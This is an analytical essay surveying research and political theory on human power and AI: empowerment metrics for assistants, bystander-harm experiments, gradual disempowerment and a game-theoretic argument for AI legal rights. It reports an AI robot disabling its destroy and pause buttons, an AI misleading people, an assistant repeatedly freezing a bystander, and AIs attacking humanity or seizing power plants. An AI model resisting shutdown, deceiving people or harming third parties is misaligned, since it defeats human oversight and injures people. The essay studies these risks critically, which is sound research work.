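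Five years later, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. The method trains the model to continue human-written programs from a given point, but only for as long as another language model can predict the text well. Where the text becomes hard to predict, there is probably a decision to make, so the assistant should stop and leave it to the programmer.

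In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, the programmers accepted them 31% more often, and they later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point, but weaker evidence about power, because the training method measures how predictable the code is, which is only loosely connected to what the programmer can achieve.

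Empowerment also ignores people's goals, a problem that better approximations won't fix. Suppose you can choose one of two remote controls. One sets a lamp to any of 1,024 shades of beige, and the other has four buttons, which open the door, turn on the heating, call a doctor and order food. The first gives you 10 bits of empowerment and the second only 2, though the second is probably more useful to you. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can make this kind of mistake to an unlimited degree.

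Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, but this doesn't work as a measure of power either. If somebody rewired the second remote control so that each button did a different button's job, an observer who knew the wiring could still tell which button you had meant to use, but you would never get what you wanted. They therefore favour measures based on whether people can attain their goals, though they don't claim that maximising any of these quantities would be safe.

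### Adding up power across people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed such a measure, and they revised its derivation in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). A goal, for them, is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability C that the person would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her individual power, in bits, is:

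I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all her possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1, for which they suggest 2. If she can choose any of eight goals and be sure of attaining it, she has 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliability. At ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, is worth 0 bits because each of the four goals contributes only ¼ to the sum.

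This measure uses a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes, whereas POWER assumes that they act optimally. A strange series of twitches that would disarm a dozen soldiers therefore doesn't count as an ability. The measure also implies that too many options can reduce a person's power. In one model, the best number of options for a somewhat error-prone person is about six, because with more she would too often pick the wrong one, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options.

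To add up power across people, Heitzig and Potham use this formula:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here the sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) controls how much the measure favours those with the least power. They chose ξ = 1 in 2025. With that value, if everyone can be sure of attaining whichever goal they pick, we divide 1 by each person's number of options and add up the results. A lower total is better. Here are some examples with three people.

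| Ann's options | Bob's options | Carol's options | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1.501 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.002 |

In the second row, Ann has lost her last choice. Bob's 998 extra options don't make up for it, and no number would if only Bob gained. Heitzig and Potham connect this protection with the idea of minimal individual rights. But in the third row Carol gains as well, and the robot would prefer to take away Ann's last choice. By their theorem, a given ξ protects a person's last choice between two options against gains by at most 2^ξ − 1 others who start with the same choice. They worry that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but at ξ = 1 it is too weak to protect one person's last choice against gains by two such people. To protect Ann against gains by a million people, ξ would have to be about 20.

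The full objective also adds up power over time and across uncertain futures, and it favours futures in which power is steady and predictable. The robot pursues it only "softly", by making better actions more likely instead of always choosing the best. Heitzig and Potham want this softer approach because their measure will almost certainly miss important aspects of power, and a robot that maximised the measure might sacrifice them.

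In a 2025 experiment, a robot and a human shared a small grid, where a locked door separated the human from the rest of the grid. Only the robot could open the door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, even though it had no information about where the human wanted to go.

Some of the predicted behaviour of more capable systems is less reassuring. Suppose the robot can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In the model, it will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It may also disable the pause button if its help is valuable enough, so it allows less interference as people depend on it more. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other if that would help them coordinate.

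Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But neorepublicans would object to a robot that people can't switch off, as they would to the disease-curing system. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might at some point start acting at random, or even try to minimise human power. This would partly answer the objection, because the robot would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it. Li and Dennis's penalty on power within a team works in a similar way.

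### The person next to the user

An assistant that empowers one person may disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this with a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind got any reward for helping or harming the bystander.

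They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had moved at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and gives the percentage in which the bystander's empowerment was lower.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
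| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Their definition counts even the smallest reduction. An assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed him would score 50%, so most of these figures are less alarming than they may look. The exception is the 96%. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the version that inferred goals froze him repeatedly whenever he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated his movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowering assistant already assumed that he would move randomly, so it had less reason to stop him.

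Other bystanders lost out in less dramatic ways. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because that wouldn't have helped the user. Whether that assistant took anything from the bystander depends on the comparison, since he was no worse off than at the start, but an assistant moving boxes at random might have let him out.

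Among the assistants trained to empower the user, the more capable ones, which could move any box, disempowered the bystander less often than those that could only move boxes next to them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the more capable assistants had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. This fits the idea that an agent with enough ways to reach its goal can gain ability without anyone else losing out, even on a crowded grid.

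The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight. Of the 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer of her goals, and there is no agreed way to weigh her success against the bystander's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's formula is one way to do this, but their key-and-door experiment included only one human, so the robot never had to choose between people.

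## Creating resources: when everyone's ability can grow

The assistants in these experiments worked on small grids, where moving a box out of one person's way could put it in another's. Elsewhere, people can often make more of what they need by digging wells, breeding better wheat and building roads, so one person can gain without anyone else losing. Thomas Hobbes used two definitions of power, and everyone can gain power this way under only one of them.

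### Hobbes's two definitions

The definition already mentioned, a person's present means of getting some future good, comes from *Leviathan* (1651). In the earlier *Elements of Law*, Hobbes says power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another", because equal opposing powers cancel out.

Suppose one village has 50 archers and its neighbour has 40, and each trains another 50. Both villages have gained power under the definition in *Leviathan*, since they can kill more deer and drive off more wolves. Neither has gained any under the definition in the *Elements*, because one village still has ten more archers than the other. *Leviathan* defines *absolute power*, which is what someone can do, while the *Elements* defines *relative power*, which is how much more someone can do than somebody else. POWER is an absolute measure, since the formula doesn't compare the agent with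 anyone.

Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, argues that Hobbes defines power neutrally in *Leviathan*, so that a persuasive speech or an honest purchase is as much an exercise of power as a threat. Hobbes then describes people who want scarce things and have no reliable law to protect them, so their safest plan is to attack first. On Read's account, one person gains at another's expense there because of these circumstances, not because of what "power" means, and enforceable laws might change that. Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes Power in the State of Nature*, had argued that even in civil society Hobbes models the sovereign's power to command on the relative conception.

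(*Leviathan* isn't entirely free of comparisons either. In the extract printed in *Hobbes on Power*, Hobbes describes natural power as a kind of "eminence", which means standing out above other people.)

Many scholars of international relations still think of power as relative. Read quotes Robert Gilpin, who accepts that two states can both grow richer but thinks that one state's gain in power is always another's loss. This makes sense if power is the ability to win a war. David Baldwin objects that states want many other things from each other, and that two states' ability to influence each other can grow at the same time. So even power over other people doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Emerson's devoted couple, who can each get a great deal out of the other, are an everyday example.

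### Power as something a society can make

Talcott Parsons objected that C. Wright Mills, in his account of America's ruling elite, considered only how people divide power and not how they produce it. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* describes Parsons's distinction as one between "power by A over B" and "the power of A and B together".

In a 1963 paper, Parsons compared governments to banks. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank lends the money to firms that build things they couldn't otherwise have built. The economy grows, and everyone may benefit. Similarly, citizens commit to obeying laws and supporting policies, and a government they trust can then do more for them than before. Parsons's example is the New Deal of the 1930s, when the US government took on a much larger role in the economy. Banks can sue borrowers and governments can punish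 lawbreakers, but Parsons thinks coercion plays only a supporting role in both cases.

Power can also shrink, as credit does when too many depositors want their money back at once and the bank fails. Parsons thought McCarthyism, the hunt for communists in 1950s America, reduced power in a similar way because it destroyed the trust that government relied on. When a society carries on routinely and makes no new commitments, power neither grows nor shrinks. One person's gain in power is then another's loss, so constant-sum politics is a special case in his theory.

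Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, objected to Parsons's comparison of power with money because power, unlike money, creates a hierarchy between people. The sociologist Anthony Giddens complained in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) that Parsons was at least as partisan as the theorists he criticised, and treated most of their concerns as unimportant. Lukes similarly objected that Parsons hid conflict. Not all of these critics thought that power was a fixed quantity, and by 1984 Giddens denied that it was.

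Read compares Parsons to an economist who can track a country's total income but not the typical household's. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to explain the first states, which appeared around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere. These states could do far more than the scattered groups before them, but Mann thinks most of their people were worse off, because they could no longer get away from their rulers. If he is right, a society's collective power can grow enormously while most of its members end up worse off.

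Hannah Arendt also thought of power as collective, but she was more interested in citizens than governments. She held that power belongs to a group, never to one person, and exists only while the group acts together. She also called power and violence opposites, which is hard to accept. She credited the Vietnamese guerrillas' success against a much better armed enemy to their organisation, but as Read points out, they also used violence very effectively.

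Lukes thought Arendt's definition was defensible but left out what students of power usually want to know, such as who dominates whom. In reply, Read argues that a public's ability to act together is also worth studying. Both seem right, and the disagreement matters less if we ask separately what a group can do together and who has power over others within it. A crowd that brings down a dictator has great collective power, and we can still ask who gives the orders in the crowd.

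The political theorist Mark Haugaard comes closer than Parsons to showing how individuals could all gain. The loser of a violent struggle for power may never get another chance, but the loser of an election keeps his vote and his party and may win next time. Both sides in an election therefore have a reason to preserve the rules. Haugaard concludes that democracy increases the total amount of political power. Read adds that this works only if the losers have a real chance of winning later, so it does little for a permanent minority.

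### A well between two farms

The critics worry that everyone can become more able while some people gain control over others. Both happen at once in the following invented example. Ruth and Sam are farmers with three options each. As before, rewards are uniformly random and each farmer can reach any option in one step and stay with it, so each has a POWER of ¾.

Ruth digs a well. She can now grow vegetables and keep cattle, among other things, so she has nine options and a POWER of 0.9. She lets Sam draw water for free, which gives him a fourth option and a POWER of 0.8. Their total POWER has risen from 1.5 to 1.7. Sam has more POWER than before, but he now has less than Ruth, whereas they used to have the same amount.

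Sam has a cistern that collects rainwater. As long as it works, he would still have his original three options if Ruth refused him water. But it leaks and needs repairs every spring, and water from the well is free, so he stops mending it. After a few years it is useless, and if Ruth refused him water then, he would have only one option.

| Situation | Ruth's POWER | Sam's POWER | Sam's POWER if Ruth refuses him water | What a refusal costs him |
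|---|---|---|---|---|
| No well | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Well, working cistern | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Well, ruined cistern | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ruined cistern, a second well nearby | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The cistern's decay doesn't change either farmer's POWER. But Sam would now lose six times as much if Ruth refused him, so by Emerson's rule she has more power over him. She might get him to sell her a field cheaply or vote for her cousin. If nothing stops her from cutting him off, she also dominates him in the neorepublican sense.

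Sam wasn't necessarily foolish to let the cistern fall apart. Suppose repairs reduce the value he gets by 0.02 a day. The cistern is worth 0.25 to him on a day when Ruth refuses him water, so repairing it is worthwhile only if he expects her to refuse on more than 8% of days. If he trusts Ruth, he can get more of what he wants by not repairing it. Li and Dennis's penalty on power would lead him to keep repairing it if he gave Ruth's power over him a weight of more than 0.08, which is the same threshold.

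If another farmer digs a second well and offers Sam water on the same terms, Ruth's refusal leaves him no worse off, unless the two owners agree to refuse him. If Sam instead had an enforceable right to water, he would still depend on Ruth's well, but she could no longer shut him out at will. How much this protects him depends on the court, because his crops will die if it takes two months to make Ruth open the gate.

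Sam might also have some power over Ruth. Suppose five of her nine options require a second person at harvest, and only Sam is available. If he refused to help, she would have four options left and a POWER of 0.8. She would therefore lose 0.1 if they fell out, and he would lose 0.3. Then Ruth buys a harvesting machine. If Sam worked for her only as a favour, both farmers have the same POWER as before, but he no longer has any power over her, while she has as much power over him as before.

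### What growth can't multiply

Ruth's well made more water available, but some goods can't become more plentiful for everyone. The economist Fred Hirsch discussed *positional goods*, whose value to a person depends on how he stands compared with others, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). If everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. If ten families want the only house with a lake view and all their incomes double, the richest family can still outbid the rest, and will probably pay about twice as much.

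Hobbes's "glory", the pleasure of being more powerful than a rival, is an extreme case. But Read notes that two people can both enjoy feeling superior as long as nothing forces them to settle which of them is right.

Land is only partly like this. Ruth's well made her land more useful without adding any, but her cattle still can't graze where Sam grows wheat. Votes are a clearer case. If everyone in a town of 1,000 voters gets a second vote, nobody's influence changes. If 1,000 new voters arrive, each original voter has half his former share of the vote, even if the newcomers make the town richer. Military advantage is relative by definition, like the difference in archers. The theorem about constant-sum games applies to contests for things like the house by the lake, because exactly one family can win.

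People can therefore become much richer and still fall behind others in their ability to get land, make laws or win a war.

### Prosperous but no longer needed

According to Kulveit and colleagues, what the harvesting machine did to Sam could happen to people in general. People steer economies, states and cultures on purpose, for example by voting, but these systems have also always needed people to run them. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is a large part of why the systems serve people fairly well, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen them run without people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. States have also needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to educate people and listen to them.

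If AI systems can do all this work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Companies that grow richer from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less influence over the economy. Eventually nearly all economic activity might serve purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can now make and share more of their art than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and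 people struggle to afford food even though the economy is booming. In Bales's terms, people would be disenfranchised in both cases and also incapacitated in the second.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People often delegate decisions and can usually take them back. Sam could rebuild his cistern, but this gets harder if he forgets how or if Ruth buys the land it stands on.

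*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a "token tax" on AI, compares the future to today's *rentier states*, which live mostly off oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. It claims that such states have little reason to look after their people, and that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In fact, most Saudis and Omanis live fairly comfortably but have little say in government, so their countries are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway's history suggests that the outcome also depends on timing, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This fits the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments stop needing their citizens' support.

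People might be able to live well and stay in charge without wages if they owned the AI systems and had AI advisers invest for them. But ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Unlike a worker who loses his savings, people who lived entirely off their shares couldn't earn a living if they lost them. Because the state would also need its citizens less, they would be relying on it more when it had less reason to protect them.

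People often answer each part of the argument by pointing to another institution, which *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* calls a shell game. They say the state can regulate the economy if it stops serving people, and a strong civic culture can correct the state if it stops responding to them. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all these institutions would be relying less on people at the same time. This is a good reply to anyone who expects one institution to make up for another's failure. It doesn't rule out that some institution could hold out, and an old constitution with independent courts might last a long time.

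Kulveit and colleagues include a graph in which wages rise for a while and then collapse as AI takes over the last tasks. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the graph follows one of several scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In that scenario, useful work can only get so complex, so machines eventually do all of it. In another, there is no such limit, and people keep their share of income, at least at first. The argument for relative disempowerment is much weaker if new work for people keeps appearing.

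Other replies question the argument's assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That seems fair for the next few years, but over decades there is more time for something to interrupt that progress. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument depends on how well today's institutions serve people, which Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged. If institutions already ignore most people, those people have less influence to lose, but they would still be less able to demand anything if nobody needed their work.

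The process may also begin before AI systems can replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, that work could take over important parts of the economy and culture while people still have jobs.

### Would capable AIs rather trade or fight?

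Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence without a fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask how to avoid the fight. They consider AI systems that have goals people don't share, can plan ahead, and are strong enough to have some chance of beating humanity but not sure to win. The companies that own such systems will want to switch them off or retrain them, and the law will back the companies. The AIs can foresee this. Salib and Goldstein model the result with these illustrative payoffs:

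| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans don't attack | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs can gain more from trading than from attacking each other. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Giving AIs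 only a right not to be switched off wouldn't help either. That right would benefit AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would have good reason to expect humans to withdraw it.

Whether trade is worth more than an attack also depends on how much the AI discounts the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth γ times as much as the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − γ), which is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted the future more steeply would prefer a successful surprise attack to any number of trades. A risk that trade will end has the same effect, so for trade to be worth more, the chance of its ending after any one trade would have to be below 0.06%. That is about 20% a year with one trade a day, or about 3% a year with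 one a week.

Fear can also ruin the arrangement. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should attack when it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. If peace is worth 10,000, it should attack only when it thinks the chance is above five in six. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would reassure both sides by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

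Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious violence today, and most studies find that countries that trade more fight less. But in these cases each side could go on offering the other something useful for a long time, and it isn't clear that people could do the same for very capable AIs.

Salib and Goldstein think an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to work, because of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work. She would do better to hire an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. Similarly, an AI might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use its computing time for something more valuable.

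Whether trade protects people from an AI depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it can pay people in food and energy, which it can spare. If it is short of energy, feeding people uses up what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power plants and let people starve, and that trade gives no protection against an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and had no limits on what it could do at once.

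Even when trade continues, it may not pay people enough to live on. Suppose an AI could do a repair itself using computing time worth 5 to it, so it will pay a person up to 5 for the repair. If chips become so plentiful that the same computing time is worth only 0.5, it will pay at most 0.5. The person may still have a comparative advantage in repairs, but he can't live on 0.5 if his food and housing cost 2 for the time the repair takes. (Better AI could also make computing time more valuable, which would raise his pay.) *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* argues more broadly that pay and bargaining power could get worse even if everyone had a job.

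Relative power also affects the terms of peace. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between AIs and people that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AIs instead have a 90% chance of winning, they can expect 72% from a war and people only 8%. Both sides still prefer peace, but people can now get at most 28%. That might be a good deal in absolute terms if the total has grown enough, though it would leave people with little influence over everything else.

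Property rights could make this worse by letting AIs grow rich and buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs keep their rights only if they didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous to people. They also oppose a right for AIs to copy themselves, and think AIs probably don't need political rights. Withholding the vote makes particular sense, since an AI that could vote and copy itself could soon outvote everybody.

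These conditions work only while people can enforce them, and trade may make them harder to enforce. If AIs supply better and cheaper vaccines, people may close their own laboratories one by one, for the same reason that Sam stopped mending his cistern. Neither side would have attacked the other, and people might be healthier than ever. But the AIs could then do great harm just by refusing to trade, unless people had kept some laboratories open, could buy from rival suppliers, or had courts that the AIs couldn't ignore.
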